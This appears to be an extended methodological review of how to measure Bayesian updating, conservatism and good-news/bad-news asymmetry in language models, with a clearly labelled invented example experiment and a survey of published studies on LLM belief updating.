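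Using several signal strengths protects the asymmetry in another way. Suppose a model judges the same program after a pass and a fail from a 60% reliable checker, and after a pass and a fail from a 90% reliable one, each in its own copy of the conversation. In log-odds:

(pass + fail at 90%) − (pass + fail at 60%) = A × (2.20 − 0.41)

The prior cancels, so its noise can't affect A. A regression with a constant also keeps that noise out of A if every program appears with every signal. The 0.17 from the example then looks like drift. This works only if the constant and δ are the same at both strengths. Augenblick and colleagues found more base-rate neglect with strong signals than with weak ones, so mirrored priors are still useful.

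### Instruments for the prior

An instrument is a variable that changes the true prior, is unrelated to errors in reporting it, and affects the posterior only through the prior. Mobius and colleagues used the difficulty of the quiz. They randomly assigned students to one of nine versions, and the average score on the easiest was five times that on the hardest. Students who took a harder version were less confident that they were in the top half of those who took it. For each student, the instrument was the average score of the other students who took the same version.

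The instrument must clearly affect the prior, which researchers check with an F-statistic. A common rule of thumb requires at least 10, and Mobius and colleagues had 16.5. Using the instrument made the estimate of δ less precise, raising its standard error from 0.011 to 0.059.

In the wider sample, using the instrument raised the estimate of δ from 0.888 to 0.977 and that of A from 0.053 to 0.099. By the formula above, correcting for noise raises A only if the priors average below 50%. The two sets of estimates imply an average prior of about −0.28 in log-odds, or 43%. Noise in the priors may therefore have hidden part of the asymmetry in this sample instead of creating it.

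Besides noise, differences in how strongly students respond to reports can bias the estimate of δ. Students who respond strongly tend to have more extreme beliefs after a few rounds, and they also move further on the next report, which can push the least-squares estimate up. Mobius and colleagues concluded that noise mattered more, since using the instrument raised the estimate. The same problem could arise in an experiment that gives several models a sequence of signals and pools the results.

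The experimenter can randomly assign background information that changes a language model's prior. For example, half the prompts might include a true statement that most programs written for one task worked, and the other half a true statement that most programs written for another task failed. Suppose the reported priors average 1.20 in the first group and 0.50 in the second, and the posteriors average 1.15 and 0.48 after equal numbers of passes and fails. Dividing the difference in posteriors, 0.67, by the difference in priors, 0.70, gives a δ of 0.96. Random errors in individual priors average out within each group.

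The statement has to appear in both the prior and the posterior conversation, and it must not change how the model interprets the checker. It might do so if the model treats tests for difficult tasks as often faulty. One check is whether b, the mean evidence weight, is similar in the two groups.

The experimenter can also ask for each prior 20 times and use the average of ten answers as an instrument for the average of the other ten. The random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they don't bias δ. The experimenter should word the question differently in each half, because otherwise both halves will share any errors the wording causes.

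### Answers of 0% and 100%

Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so Mobius and colleagues left out every student who ever gave one. Including those students' usable answers added 101 observations and produced essentially the same results.

Dropping such answers is riskier when priors are high. Suppose a Bayesian model starts at 90%, its answers vary around the correct log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, and it rounds anything above 99.5% to 100%. About 2% of its answers will be rounded to 100% after a pass from the 75% checker, and almost none after a fail. Dropping them removes the largest favourable movements and lowers β_F by about 0.05.

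Replacing an answer of 100% with a slightly smaller number makes the result depend on the number chosen. From a prior of 90%, replacing it with 99% implies an evidence weight of 2.2, and 99.9% implies 4.3. A censored regression is better because it treats 100% as "at least 99.5%" without choosing an exact value. Better still, the experimenter can avoid the problem by using priors between 20% and 80% and letting the model answer in decimals.

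Decimals also reduce rounding errors, which are larger in log-odds near 0% and 100%. The step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 in log-odds, but the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75, about two thirds of the strength of a 75% reliable signal.

### Unchanged answers and moves in the wrong direction

In each round of the quiz experiment, about 36% of students repeated their previous answer. The share who moved in the wrong direction fell from 13% in the first round to 7% in the fourth, which suggests that some of these moves were mistakes that students learned to avoid with practice. Mobius and colleagues still found conservatism and asymmetry when they dropped every unchanged answer.

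Dropping answers that move in the wrong direction can distort A even if those moves are pure noise. Suppose a model has a β_F of 0.30 and a β_U of 0.20, so A is 0.10, and its log-odds movements have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 75% reliable signals, 14% of its answers will move the wrong way after good news and 23% after bad news. Dropping these answers raises β_F to 0.37 and β_U to 0.31, which reduces A to 0.06. β_U rises more because a larger share of the answers after bad news is dropped.

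This may partly explain why a similar exclusion almost eliminated the asymmetry in the study by Buser and colleagues. But exclusions don't always have this effect, and in the quiz experiment they slightly raised the least-squares estimate of A.

Experimenters have little reason to exclude a language model's single answers for moving in the wrong direction, because they can repeat the same question 20 times and check whether the average does too. If it does, the model has probably misread the signal or reacted to something else in the prompt, and the transcripts may show which. The main analysis should include every valid answer, and a secondary analysis should apply the exclusions.

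A model may also refuse to answer or fail to give a number. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments and found that only four reported how often this happened. The usual practice was to discard invalid answers and keep asking until there were enough valid ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues recommend reporting the proportion of invalid answers. For this regression, researchers should report it separately for good and bad news, because a model that refuses mainly after severe criticism leaves a biased sample of its reactions to bad news.

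### What counts as one observation?

Ten thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 10,000 people. Wang and colleagues write that researchers usually treat each prompt to a model with a fresh memory as an independent observation, and recommend choosing the sample size by the standard methods for human experiments. Lin calls it pseudoreplication to treat a model's responses as if they came from independent participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) takes a position between the two, that answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's output but still share that model's parameters and training.

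Whether repeated answers count as independent depends on the claim. A thousand answers about one program give a precise estimate of how the model judges that program, and for that purpose they are independent. They provide very little information about how it would judge other programs. Since the regression is meant to describe how a model treats evidence in general, the programs are the sample, and repeated answers only make the estimate for each program more precise.

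The usual correction is to cluster the standard errors, which allows for correlated errors within a group. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test with each problem in several languages. Different wordings of one item are much like those translations, so they belong in the same cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them, which reduced 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters in one set of tests.

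Ignoring the clusters can make weak evidence look strong. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared how often a model refused requests under different framings. One test treated 98 sets of answers to only seven items as independent and gave a p-value of 0.001. The main test counted all 20 items once each and gave 0.007. The paper describes the first test as too lenient.

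The two probabilities in a yes-or-no question also count as a single observation, since the probability that a program fails is 100% minus the probability that it works. Farmer and colleagues had a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where each answer option contributed a data point although the probabilities had to add up to 100%. They clustered their standard errors by question.

If every item uses the same few wordings, the wordings are a second source of shared error. A multilevel model can allow for both. For item i and wording j:

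posterior = c + uᵢ + wⱼ + δ × prior + b × L + ((A + aᵢ + gⱼ)/2) × |L| + error

The terms uᵢ and wⱼ shift all the answers for an item or a wording, while aᵢ and gⱼ let the asymmetry vary across items and wordings. Without aᵢ and gⱼ, the regression would treat the asymmetry as identical for every item and wording, and the standard error of A would usually be too small. The evidence weight b can vary in the same way. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of how well AI systems grade short answers, uses a similar structure because a system may do well on one question and badly on another.

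Multilevel models also use information from all the items to improve the estimate for each, pulling the noisiest estimates towards the average. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) combines this with a rule that stops repeating an item once its answers are consistent enough, leaving more repeats for uncertain items. An experimenter who uses such a rule to save money should set it in advance.

The regression can include model as a further level only if the experiment tests enough models. Lin suggests at least 20 for stable estimates of how much models vary, and considers results from fewer than five essentially descriptive. An experiment with three models should therefore report a separate asymmetry for each rather than an average for "language models".

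Using few items can also produce false positives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a comparison of eight prompts on 20 items, without correction for multiple comparisons. One form of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, produced false differences between equally good prompts 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Free software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can calculate clustered errors and sample sizes, but the researcher must identify the clusters.

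### Evidence without a known likelihood ratio

Most evidence that models encounter, such as a reviewer's comment or a news report, has no stated reliability. The experimenter then has to get L from another source, and the choice of source determines what the coefficients mean.

Signals built for the experiment are the clearest. With a checker of stated reliability, an evidence weight of 1 means that the model moves by the correct amount. A lower weight means that it either underuses the result or treats the checker as less reliable than stated. The question should have a fixed yes-or-no answer, because otherwise the prior probability alone may not determine the correct update. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a task of this other kind, in which an observer sees k heads in n tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of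 heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 66.7% after one head in one toss, and also after seven heads in ten. But another head should raise it to 75% in the first case and only to 69.2% in the second, so the experimenter has to calculate the correct update separately for each history.

For natural evidence, people can estimate how much more likely a comment would be if the code worked than if it didn't. An evidence weight of 1 then means that the model reacts as strongly as the raters think it should. If the raters' values of L are all half the true ones, b and A both double, but the relative asymmetry, A/b, stays the same. Biased ratings are a more serious problem because they can create a false asymmetry. Suppose a favourable and an unfavourable comment both have a true strength of 1.1, but raters put the favourable one at 1.0 and the unfavourable one at 1.2. A Bayesian model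 would appear to have a β_F of 1.10 and a β_U of 0.92. A neutral control with the same comments and ratings would show the same false asymmetry, so subtracting the control's asymmetry would remove it.

Automatic scores have the same weakness. Farmer and colleagues built their evidence from sources such as verifier scores and the relevance of retrieved documents. Their shared coefficient ranged from 1.03 with ordinary prompting to 1.26 with what they call aggressive evidence scaling. A value above 1 in such a study doesn't show that a model overreacts, because the scale of the evidence is partly arbitrary.

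The last option is to take L from the model's own probabilities, as Imran and colleagues did. An evidence weight of 1 then shows only that the model is consistent with itself. They found slopes below 1 in every model but could not say why. The slope tended to be lower when the evidence texts were less probable, so the cause may lie partly in the texts rather than in how the models update. Errors in L reduce β just as errors in the prior reduce δ. If only 80% of the variance in L is genuine, a perfectly consistent model will have a β of about 0.8.

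This method can also hide the bias under study. If a model treats a fail from the 75% reliable checker as only 65% reliable, its β_U is 0.56 when measured against the stated reliability but 1 when measured against the model's own likelihoods. Built signals are therefore the best choice for testing asymmetry, and the model's own likelihoods can help show where an asymmetry comes from.

### A constructed example

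The following experiment and all its data are invented. It tests whether a model gives more weight to good news than to bad news about its own code. Earlier preference tests established that the model favours the outcome "its code works".

| Feature | Choice |
|---|---|
| Self condition | 220 programs written by the model |
| Neutral condition | 220 programs written by another model |
| Priors | In each condition, half between 20% and 45%, half between 55% and 80% |
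| Signals | A pass and a fail from checkers that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time |
| Answers | One for each of 20 wordings, each in its own copy of the conversation |
| Total | 8,800 priors and 52,800 posteriors |
| Main test | Whether A′, the asymmetry for self minus the neutral asymmetry, differs from zero |

The experimenter selects the programs using priors from a pilot study, then asks the model for new priors to use in the regression. Reusing the pilot answers would bias the regression, because programs selected for high answers tend to get lower ones the next time.

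*How many programs?* Lin recommends basing power calculations on the number of independent units, which here are programs. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose the pilot shows that the true asymmetry varies between programs with a standard deviation of 0.20, a variance of 0.040. With one answer to each of the six signals, random noise adds 0.441 to the variance of a program's estimated asymmetry. With K answers, it adds 0.441/K. Adapting a formula from Miller, the number of programs needed in each condition for 80% power at the 5% level is:

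n = 15.7 × (0.040 + 0.441/K) / (A′)²

| Answers per signal (K) | A′ = 0.068 | A′ = 0.10 | A′ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,634 | 756 | 189 |
| 5 | 436 | 202 | 51 |
| 20 | 211 | 98 | 25 |
| 100 | 151 | 70 | 18 |

Collecting more than 20 answers helps little because the differences between programs remain. The experimenter chooses 20 answers and 220 programs in order to detect an effect as large as the one in humans (0.068). The calculation assumes that each wording affects the two conditions equally.

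Matching programs across the conditions and analysing the differences within pairs would increase power if their asymmetries are correlated. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference. (Miller gives the reduction as a third in a worked example with this correlation, but his own formula gives a half.)

*The general model.* The first regression uses only the neutral condition and leaves out asymmetry. It gives a δ of 0.94 and a b of 0.82, so the language model is somewhat conservative. Estimating b separately for each signal strength gives 1.02 at 60% reliability, 0.90 at 75% and 0.79 at 90%, so the experimenter keeps separate weights in the later regressions. Adding a term for signals that agree with the prior doesn't improve the fit, and its coefficient is 0.02 (standard error 0.017).

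The final regression, which estimates the asymmetry, includes both conditions and clusters the errors by program. The table gives the estimates with their standard errors in brackets, and summarises the three evidence weights in each condition as a single b.

| Coefficient | Neutral | Self | Self minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, c | 0.02 (0.018) | 0.05 (0.018) | 0.03 (0.026) |
| Prior weight, δ | 0.94 (0.020) | 0.97 (0.020) | 0.03 (0.028) |
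| Mean evidence weight, b | 0.82 (0.010) | 0.74 (0.010) | −0.08 (0.015) |
| Asymmetry, A | 0.031 (0.017) | 0.102 (0.017) | 0.071 (0.024) |

The main test gives a p-value of 0.003. An experimenter without a neutral control would have reported an asymmetry of 0.102. Nearly a third of that asymmetry also appears when the model has no stake.

Treating all 52,800 posteriors as independent would have given A′ a standard error of about 0.017 instead of 0.024. With 100 answers per signal, the incorrect standard error would have fallen to 0.007, but the correct one would still have been 0.020.

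*Exclusions.* About 11% of single answers moved in the wrong direction, mostly after signals from the 60% checker, as expected given the noise in the answers. When the responses to each signal were averaged over the 20 wordings, only 3% did. Dropping that 3% changes A′ from 0.071 to 0.066.

The experimenter could report the result like this:

> The model gave evidence about its own code an average weight of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for another model's code (difference −0.08, standard error 0.015). The weights for favourable and unfavourable results were 0.79 and 0.69 for its own code, and 0.84 and 0.80 for the other model's code. The asymmetry was 0.071 larger for its own code (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12, p = 0.003, errors clustered by program, 220 programs per condition). Starting from 50%, this difference adds about one percentage point to the model's confidence in its own code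 after each result from a 75% reliable checker. The main test and the exclusions were registered in advance. The estimates apply to this version of the model and to programs of this kind.

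## How do language models update when nothing is at stake for them?

When a prompt states every probability and they can reason before answering, recent language models apply Bayes' rule almost exactly, so δ and β are both close to 1. They are much less accurate when they have to answer immediately or estimate the strength of the evidence themselves. In those cases, some models update too little and others too much.

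### Problems that state every number

The newest results come from *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In its main test, a model had to identify one of eight fictional proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the relevant distributions. Because the proteins were invented, no model could have memorised the answers.

Without reasoning, all five open-weight models did badly. On average, their final probability for the correct protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, the three models that allow it came very close to the Bayesian probabilities regardless of how many results they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors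 were arithmetic mistakes. The models typically used thousands of tokens to recheck an answer that was already correct.

This test measured errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence doesn't show whether a model moved too little or too far. For example, if the prior is 50% and the right answer is 75%, answers of 60% and 87% both have a divergence of about 0.05, but they imply evidence weights of 0.37 and 1.73. The results without reasoning therefore don't show whether models were conservative or over-reacted, although a divergence near zero means they did little of either.

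*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from reasoning in a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then said which one favoured red. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games, while people succeeded in about 61%, roughly as often as the best model. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. Given the evidence GPT-5 had seen after 15 rounds, the button it chose had an average probability of 52% of being the right one without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

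### How earlier models did on Grether's task

Language models quickly became good at the bingo-cage tasks. Mu and colleagues measured the efficiency of several versions of ChatGPT, meaning their chance of picking the correct cage relative to a Bayesian's. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, averaged 75%, GPT-4 averaged 93% and GPT-4o averaged 99%, compared with 96% for people. In a more limited test, o1 scored close to 100%. These models are now several generations old.

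Efficiency is a poor guide to the coefficients, because ignoring the prior and ignoring the evidence can give almost the same score. In the earlier example, cage A has a prior of 1/3 and holds four balls marked N and two marked G, cage B holds three of each, and the experimenter draws six balls. A Bayesian picks the correct cage 71.1% of the time. Someone who ignores the prior (δ = 0) is right 66.4% of the time, an efficiency of 93%. Someone who ignores the balls and always picks cage B (β = 0) is right 66.7% of the time, an efficiency of 94%. Even random choices have an efficiency of 70%.

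Mu and colleagues found the source of the errors by reading the models' written reasoning. GPT-3.5 tended to ignore the prior, an extreme form of base-rate neglect. GPT-4 generally recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made algebraic mistakes. They describe GPT-4o as progressing from understanding the rule conceptually to applying it accurately.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend on ten classic questions about biased beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two rationally, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Textbooks and websites have reprinted many questions of this kind, so some of the improvement could come from memorised answers. That makes the results on fictional proteins better evidence of the trend.

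### Why a high correlation can hide conservatism

Most evidence comes in words, without a stated reliability. Imran and colleagues tested this kind of evidence on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Their data covered ten categories, such as favourite authors, and gave 6,460 comparisons for each model.

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the observed updates in log-odds and the expected ones, which are the values of L implied by the model's own probabilities. The BCC rose steadily with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91. The BCC is related to the slope of observed on expected updates as follows:

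slope = BCC × (spread of observed updates / spread of expected updates)

If a model's observed updates have only half the spread (standard deviation) of the expected ones, its slope is at most 0.5, even with a perfect correlation. Slopes ranged from 0.295 to 0.482 across the ten models in the paper's main table, so every model under-updated by this measure.

Some of that could be an artefact, because errors in L pull the slope towards zero. The correlation limits how large this effect can be. If errors in L caused all the scatter around the line, the square of the BCC would equal the share of the variance in L that is not due to error, and dividing the slope by that square would give the true β. The last column of the table shows the slope corrected in this way for the largest listed model in each family.

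| Model | Parameters | BCC | Slope | Ratio of spreads | β if all scatter is error in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 billion | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Pythia | 12.0 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

All five corrected values are still below 1, so random error in L doesn't fully explain the low slopes of these models. It could explain the low slopes of the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, where the corrected values are 1.5 and 1.3. The correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values of L, so it would be wrong if models systematically exaggerated how strongly a text points one way.

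Exaggeration of this kind would make a low slope sensible. Suppose a model treats a checker as right 90% of the time when the checker is right only 75% of the time. The model's L is ln 9, twice the true value of ln 3. If the model moves by only half of its L, its slope is 0.5, but it ends at the correct answer.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), published by Apple, suggests that something similar happens in practice. The paper compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence, using the "information processing gap" to measure how far each deviated from a Bayesian update. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better performance on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world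 are wrong. A slope below 1 against a model's own likelihoods is therefore not necessarily a fault.

### One exponent for two weights

Farmer and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 4,975 exam-style problems. They collected probabilities for each answer option before and after showing the model evidence such as a verifier's scores. Their equation applies a single coefficient, α, to both the prior and the evidence. They estimated α at 1.163, and the equation explained about 76% of the variation in the later answers.

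A single coefficient averages δ and β. If the prior and the evidence are uncorrelated, with variances V₁ and V₂ in log-odds, then:

α = (δ × V₁ + β × V₂) / (V₁ + V₂)

Suppose the two variances are equal. A model with base-rate neglect (δ = 0.5, β = 1) and a conservative model (δ = 1, β = 0.5) then both have an α of 0.75. If their answers contain no noise, the equation has an R² of 0.90 for both. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the two weights are equal. An α of 1 wouldn't show that a model is Bayesian either, because δ = 0.6 and β = 1.4 would also produce it.

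Farmer and colleagues also tried a more flexible model with two parameters. It reduced prediction error on new problems by 17.2% compared with a simple Bayesian baseline, while the single-coefficient model reduced it by 23%. But if the two-parameter model had simply estimated δ and β separately, it would have included the single-coefficient model as a special case. With about 130,000 observations, it should then have predicted at least almost as well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that language models give the prior and the evidence equal weight.

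The size of α also varied with the task and the prompt. It was 1.05 on one set of problems and 1.26 on another, and in GPT-5.2 it was often lower in later rounds of revision. Prompts with a larger α tended to produce worse calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11 where α was 1.03, and 0.21 where α was 1.26.

### Trials at the Old Bailey

Cheng and colleagues took their evidence from trials at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Models acted as the court and read the evidence in three rounds, with no numbers for how strong it was. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated the strength of each item, and crowdworkers largely agreed with its ratings.

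Without instructions about how to update, large models gave probabilities of guilt that correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, and small models gave probabilities that correlated more weakly. Models also convicted more often when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy bias, in which models discount later evidence that contradicts their early impression.

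Only the last round can test for that bias. After one round, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases when the prosecution's best evidence came first and in 21.9% when it came last. A Bayesian would also show a gap at that point, because the two groups of trials had revealed different evidence. After three rounds, both groups have revealed the same evidence, so any remaining gap is an error.

Prompts that specified Grether's coefficients did change the verdicts. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to use a β above 1 raised its first-round conviction rate from 55.5% to 88.0% when the prosecution's best evidence came first, and from 11.6% to 41.2% when it came last. A higher β should move a belief further in whichever direction the evidence points. The rise in both orders suggests either that the model found nearly all the evidence incriminating or that the instruction made it more willing to convict in general.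 The second explanation is a form of drift, which conviction rates alone can't distinguish from the first.

Cheng and colleagues also trained three small models to follow such rules by rewarding answers close to those the equations gave. The models' average error fell by 26.5% on coefficient values outside the training range. Llama 3.1 8B's error, for example, fell from 23.7 to 17.5 percentage points, which is still large compared with the biases the regression is meant to detect.

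### Models that move too far

Gupta, Corona and colleagues concluded in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) that models broadly follow Bayes' rule when they see a series of coin flips, and that their errors come mainly from poor starting beliefs. Samanta and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They showed each model 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%.

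The wording of the question may explain part of the overshoot. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip and read the probabilities of the answers "heads" and "tails". If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for every flip is heads. A model that has learned to give the best answer might therefore put nearly all its probability on heads, even if it estimates the coin's bias correctly.

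In another of their tasks, models read a person's film ratings, judged which of four types of viewer the person was, and predicted how they would rate another film. The table gives the average distance from the Bayesian probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum.

| Model | Distance for type of viewer | Distance for next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
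| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were better at recognising the type of viewer but worse at predicting the rating. Some difference from the Bayesian answer was unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of each type's ratings and the models were given only averages. Even so, a model's errors can be quite different on two questions about the same evidence, so an evidence weight measured with one question may not apply to the other.

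In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player poker games and compared them with Bayesian calculations. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model changed its beliefs by a similar amount whether the evidence was strong or weak.

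A regression could make this model look conservative. If the spread of its updates was inflated by the same factor as their size, 3 to 6, the slope would be that factor times the correlation of 0.06, or 0.18 to 0.36. The largest Qwen model in Imran and colleagues' table had a higher slope, 0.482, even though its updates varied less than they should have. A low β can therefore come from a model that barely updates or from one that makes large updates only weakly related to the correct ones. Reporting the correlation and the ratio of spreads alongside β distinguishes the two.

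Llama also gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the Bayesian calculation. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect. In the regression, base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to a prior that the model has stated or received. Llama may instead have started with a wrong estimate of how common such hands are, which could happen even if δ were 1.

The coin, film and poker experiments all used models that are old by current standards, but newer reasoning models can over-react too. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they received new data while working on optimisation problems. The models updated more on the data than a rational agent would, and seemed to overwrite most of their prior belief in the first step.

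One of its measures, the Martingale score, is the slope from a regression of belief changes on prior beliefs, so it doesn't require a known L. A Bayesian can't expect to become more or less confident, so the slope should be zero. Suppose many claims have a prior of 70%, and 70% of them are true. After signals that are right 75% of the time, a Bayesian's average belief is still 70%. With δ = 0.5 and β = 1, the average falls to 62.7%, and with δ = 1 and β = 0.5 it rises to 71.1%. A negative score, which counts as over-reaction to new data, can therefore come entirely from neglect of the prior. That would fit the finding about the first step.

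Long interactions may add further errors. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates drifted away from Bayes' rule as a strategic game went on.

### Why urns and words give different results

An urn problem gives the prior and both likelihoods, so a model only has to recognise that Bayes' rule applies and do the arithmetic. When evidence is described in words without likelihoods, the model first has to estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Any error in that estimate carries over into the update, even if the model applies Bayes' rule correctly.

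The contrast may be smaller than these studies suggest, for two reasons. First, researchers don't know the true L of a witness statement or a sentence about someone's taste in books, so some of the apparent error comes from the benchmark. Second, many of the experiments with words used older models or did not let them reason, whereas the near-perfect results on numerical problems come from models that did. The over-reaction in the biochemical problems is the best evidence in these studies that reasoning doesn't remove the difference.

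### Choosing tasks on which an asymmetry could appear

A reasoning model that calculates its answers from a stated reliability can show little asymmetry. Suppose a model calculates in 90% of cases and judges intuitively in the other 10%, and its intuitive judgments have an asymmetry of 0.2. The measured asymmetry across all cases is then 0.02. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting 0.02 would take about 100 times as many programs as detecting 0.2, assuming the same variation between programs.

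An asymmetry is also hard to detect when the evidence is overwhelming. In the verbal scenarios of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 75.4% of GPT-4o's posteriors and 89.3% of Claude's were at least 95%. An asymmetry as large as the one Mobius and colleagues measured in students would change each report by about 0.9 percentage points near 50% but by less than 0.2 near 95%, where it would disappear if the model answered in whole numbers.

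Another drawback of the button game is that bad news about a button is almost three times as strong as good news, in log-odds. A button that shows red is 1.8 times as likely as any other to be the right one, while a button that shows green is 0.2 times as likely. A model that gave strong and weak evidence different weights would therefore appear to weight good and bad news differently, even if it responded only to strength.

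In the most suitable tasks, which fall between urn problems and ordinary prose, the experimenter knows L but the model has to judge it. Two designs could achieve this, though neither is an established test.

- **A track record.** The prompt lists 400 of the checker's past verdicts and their outcomes instead of stating that it is right 75% of the time. If 300 were correct and every reliability was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next verdict is correct is 301/402, or 74.9%. The large card decks that Augenblick and colleagues used made the proportions hard to calculate in a similar way.
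- **Comments with measured strength.** The experimenter collects reviewers' comments on programs that are known to work or fail. If one kind of comment appears in 30% of reviews of working programs and 10% of reviews of broken ones, its likelihood ratio is 3. A comment with the opposite frequencies provides bad news of equal strength. The model should not see the code itself, because the comment might then tell it less than these frequencies imply.

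A reasoning model could still count the verdicts in a track record, so the experimenter should check the transcripts for explicit calculation.

A pilot study under neutral conditions can then show which tasks are usable. Most answers should fall between about 10% and 90%, and the movements should correlate clearly with L. If the correlation is as low as in the poker study, the answers contain too little information about how the model weighs evidence. An evidence weight near 1 isn't a reason to reject a task, because β_F and β_U can differ while their average is 1.

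The prompts devised by Cheng and colleagues suggest a further check. The experimenter could tell a capable model to weight signals for one outcome by 1.2 and signals for the other by 0.8, then run the whole experiment on it. The regression should return an asymmetry of about 0.4. If the estimate is close to zero, and the transcripts show that the model tried to follow the instruction, the task would probably miss a natural asymmetry too.

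## Do language models weigh favourable and unfavourable evidence differently?

Nobody knows yet. Searches of the preprint literature have found no study that fits separate weights to favourable and unfavourable signals in a language model, and so no published estimate of the asymmetry, A, for any model. Cheng and colleagues came closest to the equation, but they used it to instruct models, not to measure them. One of their rules is called motivated updating. In the version they used, the final belief is a compromise between the prior and the Bayesian answer. This pulls beliefs back towards the prior after both good and bad news, so it is closer to conservatism than to an asymmetry.

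Several studies have measured related effects, but how much we can learn about A from each depends on whether either outcome was favourable to the model, whether the good and bad news were equally strong, and whether the analysis allowed for general errors such as conservatism.

### Wins and losses at slot machines

The best-known result comes from Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*. They had Claude 1.2, now many generations old, play an imaginary gambling game and told it to win as much money as possible. The game had four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time, and otherwise paid nothing. The model chose a machine 96 times, and each prompt listed all the earlier results.

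The researchers then looked for the learning rates that best explained the model's choices. They used a standard equation from psychology, the Rescorla–Wagner model:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The analysis used one learning rate, α₊, for payouts above the language model's estimate and another, α₋, for payouts below it. The fitted values were 0.86 for α₊ and 0.08 for α₋. If the model expected 25 cents from a machine, a 50-cent win would raise its estimate to 46.5 cents, but a payout of zero would lower it only to 23 cents. People in a matching experiment showed a similar but smaller difference.

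All seven other models that Schubert and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, also learned more from wins. In four versions of Llama 2, training on human feedback increased the gap between the two rates by about 0.21. The gap was about 0.27 smaller in the versions with 70 billion parameters than in those with 7 billion.

Two variations narrowed down the cause. In one, the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid. The model learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins, so for both machines it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. In the other, some of the results came from "someone else", and the model learned equally from that person's wins and losses. The model was also told that the other player's winnings would not count towards its total, so this comparison removed both the model's choice and its stake in the results.

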